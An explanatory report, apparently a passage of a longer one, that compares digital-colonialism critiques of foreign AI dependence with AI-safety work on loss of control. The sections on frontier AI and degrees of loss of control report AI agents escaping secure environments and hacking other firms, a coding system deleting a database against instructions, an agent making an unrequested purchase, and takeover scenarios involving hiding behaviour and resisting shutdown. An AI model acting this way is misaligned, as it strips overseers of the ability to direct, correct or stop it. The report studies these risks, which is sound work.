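# Digital colonialism critiques and the risk of losing human control over AI

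## What digital colonialism and loss of control mean

Digital colonialism is the economic and political domination of other societies through ownership of software, cloud services, chips and platforms. Critics apply the term to countries, many of them former colonies, whose schools, clinics and public offices depend on systems that a few foreign firms own and can alter. Loss of control, a term from AI safety research, means a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. The two ideas are easy to confuse because both concern power over a technology that most of the world uses but did not build.

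### One ministry, two questions

Suppose that a welfare ministry in a West African country pays to use an American firm's AI model. The model reads claims for child benefit, checks them against the civil registry and drafts a decision for a clerk to sign. After a year, the backlog is gone, half the clerks have moved to other work, and the ministry lets the model approve routine claims without a signature. This raises the questions of whether the country can govern the system and whether anyone can.

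The country has little control over the model it uses. The firm sets the price, decides when to retire a version and holds technical records that the country's own courts might want to see. The firm's home government may also intervene. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI limited the preview of its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked it to. The US government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two of its models because they were useful for cyberattacks. A ministry in Accra or Dakar would have had no say in these requests, whatever their merits.

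The firm's engineers can probably correct or switch off the model in today's benefits software, but it is less safe to assume that engineers can do this with AI systems in general. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, got out of supposedly secure internal environments at both OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked into other companies.

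Digital sovereignty is a polity's ability to govern the data, infrastructure and AI systems it relies on. Human control is the ability of people, whoever they are, to direct, correct and stop an AI system. If engineers in California can shut down the benefits model within a minute and the minister cannot, people control the system but the country lacks sovereignty over it. Suppose the ministry then cancels the contract and installs an open-weight model on servers in its own capital. The developer of such a model publishes its trained parameters so that others can run and alter it. The country has gained a good deal of sovereignty. But if the model has a flaw that nobody knows how to detect or correct, the ministry's officials have the same problem the firm's engineers had, and probably fewer people to work on it.

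### Frontier AI and misalignment

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so last year's frontier model is ordinary this year. "General-purpose" means that one system can write, program, translate and plan. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which largely explains why the ministry rents. Governments started that report series at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its advisers include nominees from Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, but they gave only technical feedback, and the writing team had full discretion over the text.

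Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. ("Pursues" describes behaviour and does not imply consciousness.) It arises because developers train a model on examples and feedback, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and cannot fully predict what it will learn. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this goes wrong. Sometimes the training target is a poor stand-in for the real aim. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human judges that they were right, without making them right more often. In other cases the target is sound but the system learns the wrong lesson. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

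The short definition suggests more agreement than there is about whose intentions count. Bengio and colleagues say the intentions could be those of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on context. A model used by the ministry might do exactly what its American developer intended, such as rejecting any claim with incomplete papers, and so fail the rural mothers whose births no registrar ever recorded. The developer could call that model aligned, but the claimants would have good reason to disagree. Critics of digital colonialism are mostly interested in this mismatch between the people who set a system's aims and the people who live with the results, whereas researchers who worry about loss of control are concerned with a system whose aims match nobody's.

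### What counts as losing control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". By this definition, a model that obeys a foreign company against the wishes of an African government is not out of control, because the company still controls it.

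Loss of control would require three things. AI systems would need sufficient capabilities, including the ability to hide their behaviour from overseers, carry out long plans and resist being shut down. They would need a propensity to use those capabilities against human control, either because they were misaligned or because someone directed them to. And people would have to deploy them where they could do damage, with access to important infrastructure and permission to act on it. A country that builds no frontier models still makes deployment choices, as the ministry did when it dropped the clerk's signature.

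Some experts consider loss of control over AI implausible, while others consider it a serious risk that could lead to human extinction. One review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), found only "weak plausibility" for such scenarios but still recommended that governments keep monitoring the capabilities that might lead to them.

People can also lose control of AI without any system resisting them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control to include both AI systems that actively undermine control and people who passively cede it. If every ministry, bank and hospital did what the invented ministry did, a society might no longer have the staff or the knowledge to run itself without AI after ten years. This passive form is the closest concept in the safety literature to what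 critics of digital colonialism call dependence. Bengio and colleagues define the passive form in their glossary, but their chapter on loss of control covers only the active form.

### Degrees of loss of control

Some definitions of loss of control include both an AI agent wiping a database by mistake and human extinction. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, tried to organise this range in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). The team read 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for the team to estimate the harm they would cause. It plotted these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt).

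The lowest degree is Deviation, which causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Stix and colleagues cite real cases in which a coding system deleted a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought something for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option. They do not count Deviation as loss of control proper, since none of the concrete scenarios in the literature was so mild.

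Bounded loss of control means great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one such scenario, an AI system locks human administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually pull the systems offline, and recovery is slow. Eight of the 12 scenarios were Bounded. The other four were Strict loss of control, which is permanent and affects all of humanity, and all four ended in extinction. Stix and colleagues add that events in one country could cause a Strict loss of control that affects every other country, so even a state with no AI industry has an interest in how others run theirs.

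The scheme is useful for sorting claims, but the graph is less exact than it looks. The team used the same estimate of economic damage for severity and persistence, so the graph in effect has one axis. The threshold between Deviation and Bounded, about $1.4 billion, is also based on the United States. It is an inflation-adjusted figure from a 2011 US government assessment of threats to the homeland, and the team chose it because most of the literature sets its scenarios in that country. In a country with an annual output of $14 billion, an AI failure that destroyed a twentieth of that output would cost $700 million and still rank as a Deviation. Stix and colleagues say that their boundaries are approximate, and other governments could set their own, but anyone applying the scheme to a small economy should lower the threshold first.

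Stix and colleagues compared their degrees of loss of control with the definition in the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which included the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". They pointed out that this wording left open whether a scenario counts if people can regain control, but only at enormous expense. The 2026 edition keeps the phrase in its summary and glossary, but its chapter on loss of control also includes scenarios where regaining control is "extremely costly". Much of Bounded loss of control therefore falls within the newer definition.

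Bengio and colleagues define loss of control by whether people can recover it, while Stix and colleagues sort events by the damage they cause. A system that copied itself across thousands of servers, defeated every attempt at removal and did little harm for years would meet the first definition on a literal reading, but it would hardly register on Apollo's graph. The first approach seems better for a government that wants early warning, while the second is more practical for deciding how large an emergency budget to keep.

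### Colonialism, coloniality and the "Global South"

In its strict sense, colonialism involves taking land and ruling the people on it. Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025), in *Same Stereotypes, Different Term*, treat it as one form of imperialism, the wider practice by which a centre of power controls the places around it. Software firms have not annexed territory, so "digital colonialism" needs some other link to the colonial past. Writers often find that link in coloniality, the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano's word for hierarchies of power, labour and knowledge that outlast formal colonial rule. For example, British rule in Ghana ended in 1957, but coloniality is present if Ghanaian researchers must still publish in English, on questions that foreign funders choose, for their work to be treated as knowledge. The theories that apply this idea to data and platforms differ a good deal.

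"Global South" is a contested label for countries in Africa, Latin America, Asia and the Pacific with a history of colonial rule or economic subordination. Membership doesn't depend on latitude, so the term includes Mexico but not Australia. The American activist Carl Oglesby used it in a 1969 essay against the Vietnam War. It spread in the 1980s after the German politician Willy Brandt drew a line between rich and poor countries based on income per head, and many people came to consider it more polite than "Third World" and "developing countries" and preferred it for that reason.

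Radiya-Dixit and Christin asked 20 scholars and practitioners of AI ethics about the term "Global South". Many disliked how much it lumps together. A South African interviewee, whom they call Palesa, described China building internet cables in Africa in the name of a shared South and objected that "their Global South and our Global South is not the same." A Black Brazilian said that Black Brazilians are often closer in experience to lower castes in India than to the white elites of São Paulo. Others complained that the term has become shorthand for backwardness in technology and law. An Ethiopian researcher recalled a panel whose facilitator kept asking about AI regulation "in Africa", treating more than fifty countries as if they had one policy.

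Yet 18 of the 20 had used the term in their own published material, only two in an openly critical way. Several explained that reviewers and funders in the United States and Europe expect it. Some also valued it as a way to express solidarity. "Majority World" and "Global Majority" avoid implying that these places lack something, but they hide differences just as much. Radiya-Dixit and Christin therefore advise writers to name the country or community they mean. Their sample was small, highly educated and entirely English-speaking, so it cannot show how common these views are. But the interviews do give good reason to be suspicious of any person or government that claims to speak for the Global South on AI.

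### Three positions and the people who hold them

Critics of digital colonialism fall into roughly three groups on the risk of advanced AI escaping human control. Some hold that warnings of AI catastrophe are a colonial distraction that draws attention, money and authority away from harm already being done. Others keep the word "catastrophe" but define it from the experience of peoples who have already lived through the destruction of their societies. A third group argues that self-determination requires human control over AI, because no nation can govern a system that nobody can direct or stop.

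Sorting these positions by geography would be a mistake, because a writer's origin, workplace and subject can all be in different places. Half of Radiya-Dixit and Christin's interviewees worked at institutions in the United States, Canada, Germany or Ireland, but all 18 who reported an ethnicity or country of origin had roots in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Several leading theorists of digital colonialism also work in Britain or the United States. Nick Couldry, of the London School of Economics, developed the theory of data colonialism with Ulises Mejias, of the State University of New York at Oswego. Shakir Mohamed, a South African, co-wrote an influential 2020 paper on decolonial AI while at DeepMind, Google's laboratory in London. One of the paper's cases is the testing of political technology on voters in Nigeria.

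## How scholars explain dependence on foreign AI firms

Many countries have bought foreign machines without becoming colonies, so critics of digital colonialism have to explain how AI is different. They usually argue that foreign firms collect data from poorer countries, hire workers there for the lowest-paid tasks, own the computers that run the software, set the rules and take most of the profit. In their account, the firms then spend the profit on more data and computers, which widens the gap and makes it harder for these countries to stop relying on them. The critics agree on most of these steps but disagree about which are colonial.

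### Data extraction

A firm with many users collects a lot of data, uses it to improve its AI services and so attracts more users, who supply more data. A local rival that starts later has less data and a worse product, so it falls further behind even if nobody tries to block it. Michael Kwet describes this loop in *Digital colonialism* and compares it to the colonial trade in which colonies sent raw materials to the mother country and got them back as manufactured goods.

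The essay's main case is South African schools. At the time, Microsoft had contracts with at least five of the country's nine provincial education departments and was training teachers to use its software. It also gave the national department a proposal to collect data "for the lifecycle of the user", starting at school and continuing into adulthood for anyone who kept a Microsoft account. The idea was to let the government study how education affects employment. Many poor families rely on the state or a company for a free device, so whoever supplies it also decides which software a child grows up with, and some of those children later become programmers who prefer that software.

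Collecting data makes a country dependent on a firm when nobody else can offer as good a service without that data. If a firm merely copied a province's pupil records, the province would lose privacy but could still hire another firm the next year. This is probably most true of services that learn from their own users, such as search and advertising. *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power* (Muldoon and Wu, 2023) points out that developers of large AI models often scrape training data from the web without consent or pay data workers to produce it. A government that kept all its records at home would protect its citizens' privacy but would still have to rent the model.

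In the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), the journalist Karen Hao argues that calling countries of the Global South "data rich" reinforces colonial dynamics, because the label makes it easier for outsiders to extract their data and minerals.

### Outsourced data labour

Before a company can sell an AI product, people usually have to label images, rate answers or remove violent videos. In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) discuss these "ghost workers", who work remotely through online platforms or for specialist annotation companies. In extreme cases the workers are prisoners, or poor people in places with few labour laws. Mohamed and colleagues accept that the work can bring income and flexible hours, but say it pays very little and offers few protections.

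Kwet reports that a content moderator in India could earn as little as $3,500 a year, even after a raise from $1,400. Elite programmers at the big technology companies earned $250,000 or more, about seventy times as much. These figures are several years old, so the gap may have changed.

The division of labour behind low pay can also produce dependence. Muldoon and Wu describe stable, well-paid jobs gathering in Western technology hubs while precarious and dangerous ones go to the majority world. Someone who spends three years removing violent videos learns little about building the model that will take over the job. The employer can also move the contract to a cheaper country, where the workers usually can't follow.

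Minerals are harder for the theory to explain because technology companies depend on a poorer country for them. The Democratic Republic of the Congo supplies more than 70% of the world's cobalt, which manufacturers need for batteries. Kwet responds that owning the resource has not brought poorer countries good pay for their work. Lithium miners in Chile earned between about $1,430 and $3,000 a month, while miners in Australia earned around $9,000. These figures show that the industry pays unevenly, but not that AI caused the difference, since wages in Australia are higher in most jobs.

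### Ownership of cloud services and chips

Free and open-source software once gave poorer countries a partial defence against dependence on foreign software, because its licences let anyone use, study, change and share a program. Peru's government, for example, tried to use it in place of Microsoft's products. Kwet argues that cloud services took away much of this defence, because the program now runs on the supplier's computers. A ministry may have the legal right to change a program but no access to the computer running it. When Kwet wrote, four American companies, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and IBM, led the cloud market outside the United States and China.

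A government can ask the firms to build their data centres in its country, as India has done. Around the time of India's 2026 AI Impact Summit, companies promised to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in Indian data centres, and the government announced 20-year tax holidays for them. Vijay K. Tiwari and Kaif Siddiqui, two Indian legal scholars writing in The Wire, expect India to gain little from this. They argue that data centres create few jobs, most of which end when construction does. They also ask whether India is helping to build the infrastructure that will destroy its own IT industry, which AI coding tools already threaten. A foreign firm that owns a data centre in India still decides who may use the machines and on what terms, even though India supplies the land and water.

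Tiwari and Siddiqui also worry about electricity and water use. Kwet disagrees with many fellow critics on this, and in *Digital Degrowth and 'Smart' Cities* calls concern over the carbon, energy and water use of data centres "wildly overstated" at the global level. In 2020 the information and communications industry used 4% of the world's energy, and data centres accounted for about a quarter of that. These figures predate most of the AI building boom. Kwet accepts that the local problems can be acute.

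Advanced chips are even harder to replace than data centres. The historian Quinn Slobodian notes in *Digital Bandung*, an essay for The Ideas Letter, that China has built its own hardware, software and apps, except for high-end AI chips. Small African and Latin American states have far less money and fewer engineers than China, so they have little hope of making these chips soon.

### Imported standards and knowledge

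A country can also come to depend on foreign rules. Mohamed and colleagues cite a review of AI ethics guidelines worldwide that found richer countries were shaping the debate, while Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were under-represented. Companies in the countries that write the rules have a head start in following them, and latecomers must adapt to choices made for other economies. India, Indonesia and South Africa resisted this at the 2019 G20 summit by refusing to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on cross-border data flows, because they did not think it reflected their interests.

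More often, governments copy foreign approaches to governing AI. In *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa*, Effoduh (2026) examines the African Union's Continental AI Strategy and several national initiatives. Effoduh argues that they import foreign models of governance with little adaptation to local legal traditions or ways of knowing, and calls this "normative mimicry". It creates dependence because officials who borrow a foreign law will often need foreign advisers to tell them how to apply it.

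Software can also carry its makers' assumptions. The Ethiopian cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane calls this the "algorithmic colonisation of Africa". In Muldoon and Wu's summary, Birhane argues that imported systems impose Western values and leave local technology industries poorer. In 2020, Birhane gave the example of Nigeria, which imported 90% of the software it used. That figure measures how much software Nigeria imports, but not how well any particular program suits Nigerians.

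### Profits captured abroad

The broadest figures on ownership come from Kwet's 2024 book *Digital Degrowth*, which tallied the world's top 1,000 technology companies by country. American firms made up 55% of the companies but had 59% of the revenue and 77% of the stock-market value. Chinese firms made up 6% of the companies, with 11% of the revenue and 6% of the value. All other countries combined, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and all of Europe, had 39% of the companies, 30% of the revenue and 17% of the value.

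The tally is at least two years old, and the sums involved have since grown substantially. InsideIIM's *Forbes Global 2000 Is Out* (2026) reports that the AI-linked companies on Forbes magazine's list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies were worth $41.4 trillion, up from $23.9 trillion a year earlier. Part of the rise came from an increase in the number of such companies, from 186 to 209. The American share may have risen or fallen since the tally.

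Stock-market value is also a poor measure of profit, because it depends on what investors expect. Kwet cites the economist Sean Starrs, who counted profits among the Forbes 2,000. American firms took 76% of the profits in software and services, and Chinese firms took 10%. In technology hardware, the shares were 63% and 6%. These numbers are older than Kwet's tally, but the pattern is the same.

To explain why the profits stay where they are, Kwet draws on the Argentine economist Cecilia Rikap, who writes about "intellectual monopolies". Such a company owns the patents and the brand and knows how to organise everyone else's work. Apple is the usual example. Foxconn, a Taiwanese company, assembles the phones and miners in the Congo dig up minerals for the batteries, but Apple can bargain all of them down because it controls the design and access to customers. Rikap applies the same reasoning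 to research. Poorly funded universities in poorer countries make discoveries they lack the money or expertise to patent, and large companies profit from them. A country can therefore take part in the technology industry for decades without gaining much power over it.

Slobodian points out that more than half of Americans have a stake in the big technology companies, through shares they own or through pensions and mutual funds. The money therefore does not all go to a few billionaires. For example, part of a retired Ohio teacher's income may come from fees paid by a ministry in West Africa.

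### Data colonialism, US empire and algorithmic coloniality

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias first published their theory of data colonialism in *Data colonialism* (2018) and compared it with its rivals in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2021). They argue that turning human life into data for profit is a new seizure of resources, on a par with the seizure of land, resources and labour that began historical colonialism. They mean this literally, whereas the geographer Jim Thatcher and colleagues had proposed the term in 2016 only as a metaphor.

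The literal claim depends on a view of economic history. Couldry and Mejias follow historians such as Sven Beckert, who argue that slavery and plantations were central to capitalism's growth, rather than a crude early stage that it left behind. Colonisers took the land first, and the proceeds helped make industrial capitalism possible. Couldry and Mejias think today's data grab could likewise help make a new form of capitalism possible, although they concede that it is too early to say how people will justify it.

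Suppose two women use the same American map app, one in Lagos and one in Chicago. Couldry and Mejias would say that the company is appropriating both women's lives as data, though the effects are probably worse in Lagos, where they add to those of the older colonialism. Kwet would say that only the woman in Lagos lives under digital colonialism, because Kwet uses the term for the domination of "another nation or territory". Mohamed and colleagues would ask, for instance, whether the app's algorithm works worse for one of the women, or whether the company tested it on one of them first.

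One of the best examples Mohamed and colleagues give of "algorithmic coloniality" is the testing of new tools. The British firm Cambridge Analytica tried out political tools during Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, partly because those countries had weaker data protection laws than Britain. Mohamed and colleagues say the firm intended to use the tools later in American and British elections. That order fits Nigeria better than Kenya, which voted after both the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American election. Other examples come from rich countries. New Zealand's government first used its predictive tools for child welfare on Māori families, and the data firm Palantir tested predictive policing in New Orleans without public approval, which mostly affected Black residents.

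Kwet's theory seems the most useful for explaining why a *country* becomes dependent, because it is about one nation's power over another. Couldry and Mejias describe an injustice that Ghanaians share with Americans, so their theory alone cannot explain why Ghana rents its AI from the United States and not the other way round. They object that Kwet's account is little more than surveillance capitalism in a formerly colonised setting, and that it neglects the colonial hierarchy of knowledge. This objection has some merit, since Kwet says much more about contracts and hardware than about imported ideas.

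Kwet's theory also fits China awkwardly. Couldry and Mejias see data colonialism as having two poles, China and the West, whereas Kwet sees one empire, run from the United States. Kwet argues that Chinese technology companies dominate mainly inside China, apart from a few products such as Huawei's 5G equipment, surveillance cameras and TikTok. Kwet's ownership figures support that view for the world as a whole, but they don't show which country's companies a particular government depends on. A ministry might run its files on Huawei's equipment, for example. The Social Science Research Council, an American research body, describes China as a dominant builder of Africa's digital infrastructure and reports that Huawei has pledged over $400 million for data centres and 5G labs on the continent.

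Muldoon and Wu try to analyse economics and knowledge together, drawing on Aníbal Quijano. His "colonial matrix of power" covers control of the economy, political authority, gender and sexuality, and knowledge, with each kind of control supporting the others. European rulers, for example, justified taking labour and land by treating Europeans as producers of knowledge and everyone else as objects of study. In a hypothetical AI case, a foreign model for assessing benefits might assume that a child lives with two married parents. Using it would send fees abroad and also determine what counts as a family and whose paperwork counts as proof. Muldoon and Wu think the theory of data colonialism leaves too much of this out because it focuses on extraction.

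### Latin American and South Asian arguments

Quijano's idea came out of Latin America, and writers there have taken it in several directions. Paola Ricaurte, a feminist scholar in Mexico, argues that the habit of treating data as the best form of knowledge is an expression of colonial power. In a passage quoted by Mohamed and colleagues, Ricaurte says this habit imposes "ways of being, thinking, and feeling" and denies that alternative worlds exist. Renata Avila, a Guatemalan lawyer, is more concerned with infrastructure. As Muldoon and Wu report, Avila thinks the dominant powers are now "technology empires" rather than states. Kwet, by contrast, treats the companies and the American state as partners, citing the surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, under which the companies shared data with the National Security Agency.

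Giselle Ferreira and her co-authors studied education in Brazil and found the resemblance to Kwet's South African case "striking". They write that when big American companies give technology to disadvantaged students, the companies extract data freely and process it as if local differences did not matter. Similar evidence from two continents makes it less likely that South Africa is an exception, although Ferreira and her colleagues were already using Kwet's ideas when they made the comparison.

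The communication scholars María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord doubt that the theory of data colonialism applies as well to Latin America. They argue that the region's weaker information infrastructure has kept companies from turning life into data as thoroughly as they have in Europe and North America. Couldry and Mejias call this an important point but reply that China went through the same change in less than half a century. They add that American companies are already working to close the gap, partly by offering their machine-learning expertise to Latin American welfare systems. The invented West African ministry is in a very similar situation.

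Tiwari and Siddiqui consider caste, which the grand theories mostly ignore. They recall a 1991 memo in which Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, called the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in the lowest-wage country "impeccable". They fear that companies facing protests against data centres in rich countries will apply the same logic to India and build them near Dalit and tribal communities, whose objections Indian officials find easy to overlook. This is a prediction, and they do not name a site where it has happened. But their argument corrects the common assumption that India depends on foreign firms in a uniform way, since the Indians who lose their water are different from those who sign the contracts.

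### Eight African stories about AI

African writers and governments tell several stories about AI, only some of them about dependence. Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh and Scott Timcke sort these stories into eight "frames" in *The stories shaping Africa's AI future* (2026), an essay for the magazine Africa Is a Country. They ask what each one helps people notice and what it encourages them to miss, without trying to decide which is correct.

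| Frame | What people who use it stress | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| African renaissance 2.0 | AI as a way to skip slow industrialisation, as in the African Union's strategy | Debt, dependence and unequal ownership |
| Vulnerability | Surveillance, bias and weak safeguards | Africans who shape technology themselves |
| Anti-colonial | Foreign control of data, minerals, labour and infrastructure | Differences within Africa, and African bargaining |
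| Sovereignty | State authority over infrastructure and rules, as in South Africa's cloud policy | The gap between declaring authority and having it |
| Ubuntu | Community and mutual recognition in place of individualism | Who owns the infrastructure and the capital |
| Linguistic justice | AI that works in languages such as Yoruba, Wolof and Zulu | Foreign ownership of systems that speak them |
| Market pragmatism | Common rules that attract trade and investment | Labour, ownership and democratic accountability |
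| Frugal innovation | Cheap tools that work offline | The need for public investment |

The dependence argument belongs mainly to the anti-colonial and sovereignty frames. Nyamnjoh and Timcke warn that the two are easy to confuse, because governments can use the anti-colonial critique to support their own claims to authority. A president may correctly complain that foreign firms control the country's data, then ask to control it personally. Nyamnjoh and Timcke caution against assuming that the state will liberate people.

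AI also inspires hope in Africa, though the literature on dependence can give the impression that Africans mostly experience it as something foreigners do to them. The African Union's AI strategy is optimistic about growth. Many users are optimistic too, according to the digital anthropologist Payal Arora, whom Heba Abdelsattar (2025) interviewed in *Fear is a privilege* about the contrast between optimism in the Global South and pessimism in the West. Critics can be hopeful as well. One told The Republic, in *Who Do We Imagine AI Is Built By and Built For?*, "We're not anti-AI", and said the aim was to question the assumptions behind how people make and use these technologies.

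### Whether the analogy understates colonial violence

Segura and Waisbord argue that it is wrong to call technology companies' methods colonialist, because European colonisers killed, enslaved and starved people in enormous numbers and the companies have done nothing comparable to their users. They prefer the term "data extractivism", which keeps the idea that companies take something valuable but drops the comparison with conquest.

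Couldry and Mejias accept that the new colonialism differs from the old. In *Interview with Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias*, they told Teresa Numerico that people often ask them whether using TikTok makes someone the same as a slave on a plantation, and that their answer is "Obviously not." When their book *Data Grab* came out in 2024, they likewise told Anna D'Alton that there is no one-to-one match between the two colonialisms. But they think violence was only one of colonialism's methods, and that officials relied more on law, record-keeping and supposedly scientific classification as colonial rule settled in. In their view, what makes something colonial is a vision of the world's resources that lets a few people claim them all. They also say that some of the harm is still brutal. For example, badly paid workers in the Philippines watch certain violent videos so that users in rich countries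 do not see them.

This reply is only partly convincing. Colonial rule did work through paperwork as well as guns, but the paperwork was effective because force backed it. Couldry and Mejias often compare clicking "accept" on terms and conditions that nobody reads to the Requerimiento, a document that Spanish conquerors read out to Indigenous people who could not understand it, demanding that they accept Spanish rule and the Catholic Church or face dispossession and enslavement. The consent is a fiction in both cases, but a person who refuses the terms and conditions only loses an app. Slobodian adds that people under direct colonial rule could hardly fail to notice it, while most users need someone else to point out that a company is harvesting their data.

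The objection is weaker against Kwet, whose theory includes the state's power to use force. Kwet's examples include a Microsoft surveillance platform that police in Brazil and Singapore bought, and patrol vehicles with facial-recognition cameras in Cape Town and Durban. The objection also doesn't apply to the economic mechanisms. A school system that cannot leave Microsoft is in the same position whether scholars call it colonised or locked in. The word "colonialism" adds the historical claim that earlier conquest helps to explain why some countries own the technology and others label the data. Mohamed and colleagues support this claim by noting that many ghost workers live in former colonies. That is suggestive, but low wages and widespread English would attract the same employers, and more detailed research would be needed to show how much of the pattern comes from colonial rule.

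### Whether the analogy denies Africans agency

Nyamnjoh and Timcke object that the anti-colonial frame can "externalise agency too completely", meaning that people who use it may explain everything that happens in Africa by what outsiders want. In 2017, the sociologist Antonio Casilli similarly warned against assuming that every unequal relationship between countries is neocolonial. Casilli saw this assumption as a kind of orientalism because it treats formerly colonised countries as places that can only undergo change.

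Oluwakorede Ajibona, in *Beyond Digital Colonialism*, goes further and argues that the concept of digital colonialism is imprecise and harmful. Ajibona says that African states negotiate technology deals to advance their own plans for modernisation, and that describing them as victims of colonisers hides this bargaining. That description could also provoke a nationalist backlash or lead countries to withdraw from the technology. Ajibona is criticising theories like Kwet's, while Stefano Calzati (2021), in *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”*, criticises Couldry and Mejias for treating colonialism as a fixed essence. Calzati thinks this leads them to misunderstand China in particular.

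The theorists anticipated some of this. Mohamed and colleagues warn that talk of powerful centres and weak peripheries can reduce real lives to "West and the rest", and they caution scholars against speaking for the oppressed. Couldry and Mejias believe that companies everywhere are trying to turn life into data, but deny that the attempt goes the same way everywhere. They insist that resistance is always local, and praise Mirca Madianou, who studies how aid agencies use data on refugees, for stressing that people in the Global South resist. In Latin American studies, *Against decolonial reductionism* warns against a reductive use of decolonial ideas and draws on the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, whose method centres on individual agency.

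In these replies, agency mostly means the ability to resist. Ajibona means the agency of an official who signs a contract because it benefits the government or the official personally. Slobodian offers a better way to include such officials in the theory. European empires usually ruled through local intermediaries, known as compradors, who supplied goods or governed on the empire's behalf and profited from it. If digital empires work the same way, Africans can have agency and still be dependent. A minister who gains votes or money from a foreign system has a reason to keep it, which makes the dependence harder to end.

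Slobodian also thinks critics ignore how much ordinary users enjoy these services, and asks what happens if people don't want to be liberated. Couldry and Mejias admit they may benefit from the system themselves. Mejias had already distinguished users like these from the people colonialism has hurt most, writing in *Some thoughts on decolonizing data* (2019) that even privileged people can learn from those who have resisted it for centuries. But people often depend on the services they enjoy, and those who are glad to have a free messaging app can still have no say when its owner changes the terms.

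Kwet's own evidence includes Africans who choose the technology for their own purposes. In South Africa, Panyaza Lesufi, the premier of Gauteng province, announced a plan to put facial-recognition cameras on "every street". Kwet doubts that this will happen soon, but companies such as Vumacam have already installed more than 18,000 networked cameras. American cloud companies may profit from the cameras, and Kwet says that such networks help to keep poor Black people out of wealthy neighbourhoods.

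## What the main digital-colonialism texts say about AI escaping human control

South Africa's camera networks also appear in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (Birhane, 2020). Birhane writes that Vumacam's software flags mostly Black people for "unusual behaviour", most often manual workers such as builders. The essay is about what powerful people do with AI. Birhane does not ask whether those people could lose control of it, and neither do most of the other critics compared here.

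### Seven texts from 2020 to 2025

The comparison covers seven texts that are free to read in full and treat AI or data as a source of foreign power over other societies. Three are about Africa: Birhane's essay, *Artificial intelligence, digital colonialism, and the implications for Africa’s future development* (Salami, 2024) and *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025). The Latin American text is a talk by Paola Ricaurte Quijano, *AI Ethics for the majority world*. Two more are interviews, one with Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias by D’Alton, and the other, *Interview with Nick Couldry*, by the Brazilian legal scholars Alves and Morato in 2025. The seventh is the paper on decolonial AI by Mohamed and colleagues.

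Seven texts are too few to represent the whole literature. None comes from South Asia, none is by Michael Kwet, and Couldry and Mejias appear only in interviews. Neither interviewer asked about AI escaping control, so Couldry and Mejias's silence on it is weaker evidence of their views than it would be in a book. The texts also aren't independent, since Salami cites Birhane, and Segun and colleagues cite Salami. Some African critics also doubt the vocabulary. Barrett (2026), in *Toward Self-Determined AI Development in Africa*, questions whether "data colonialism" is an adequate term, and a selection built around such terms will miss some critics who share those doubts.

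| Text | Date | Extinction, catastrophe, alignment or loss of control to AI | Who loses control, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birhane | 2020 | None | Africans, to Western technology monopolies |
| Mohamed and colleagues | 2020 | Alignment | Poorer countries and marginalised groups, to powerful states and companies |
| Ricaurte Quijano | 2023 | Catastrophe, meaning the destruction of the planet by extraction and unlimited growth | The majority world, to those who develop and deploy AI |
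| D’Alton | 2024 | None, though Couldry and Mejias call social media "out of control" | The public, to corporations |
| Salami | 2024 | None | African countries, to foreign technology companies |
| Alves and Morato | 2025 | None, though Couldry mentions the climate emergency | Societies everywhere, to big technology companies and the US government |
| Segun and colleagues | 2025 | Existential and catastrophic risk, alignment and "loss of control" | African states, to foreign powers and companies; armies, to armed groups |

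In the sample, only Mohamed et al. and Segun et al. discuss AI safety as a research field, and nobody describes an AI system acting outside everyone's control. Four explanations for this are plausible, and several can apply to the same author.

### Writing before the 2023 debate

Publication dates partly explain the lack of discussion about AI escaping human control. Segun and colleagues credit the 2023 Bletchley Park summit with making AI safety a global policy issue. Birhane published in August 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people outside the field were discussing this risk.

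The idea was available in 2020, however, and Mohamed and colleagues used part of it that year. They discuss the Asilomar principles, guidelines from 2017 that focused on autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. They call both topics "critical issues", but object that the guidelines did not account for conflict zones in developing countries, which are the first to feel risks to peace and security. They also fault the guidelines for not separating social safety from technical safety.

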